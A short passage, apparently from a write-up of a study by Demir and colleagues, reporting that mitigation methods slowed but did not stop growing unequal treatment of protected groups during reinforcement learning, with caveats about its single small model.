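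The methods slowed the growth of the differences during reinforcement learning, but none stopped it, and the final models treated the groups less equally than the starting model did. Demir and colleagues tested one small model and two protected attributes, so the size of the effect may differ in larger systems.
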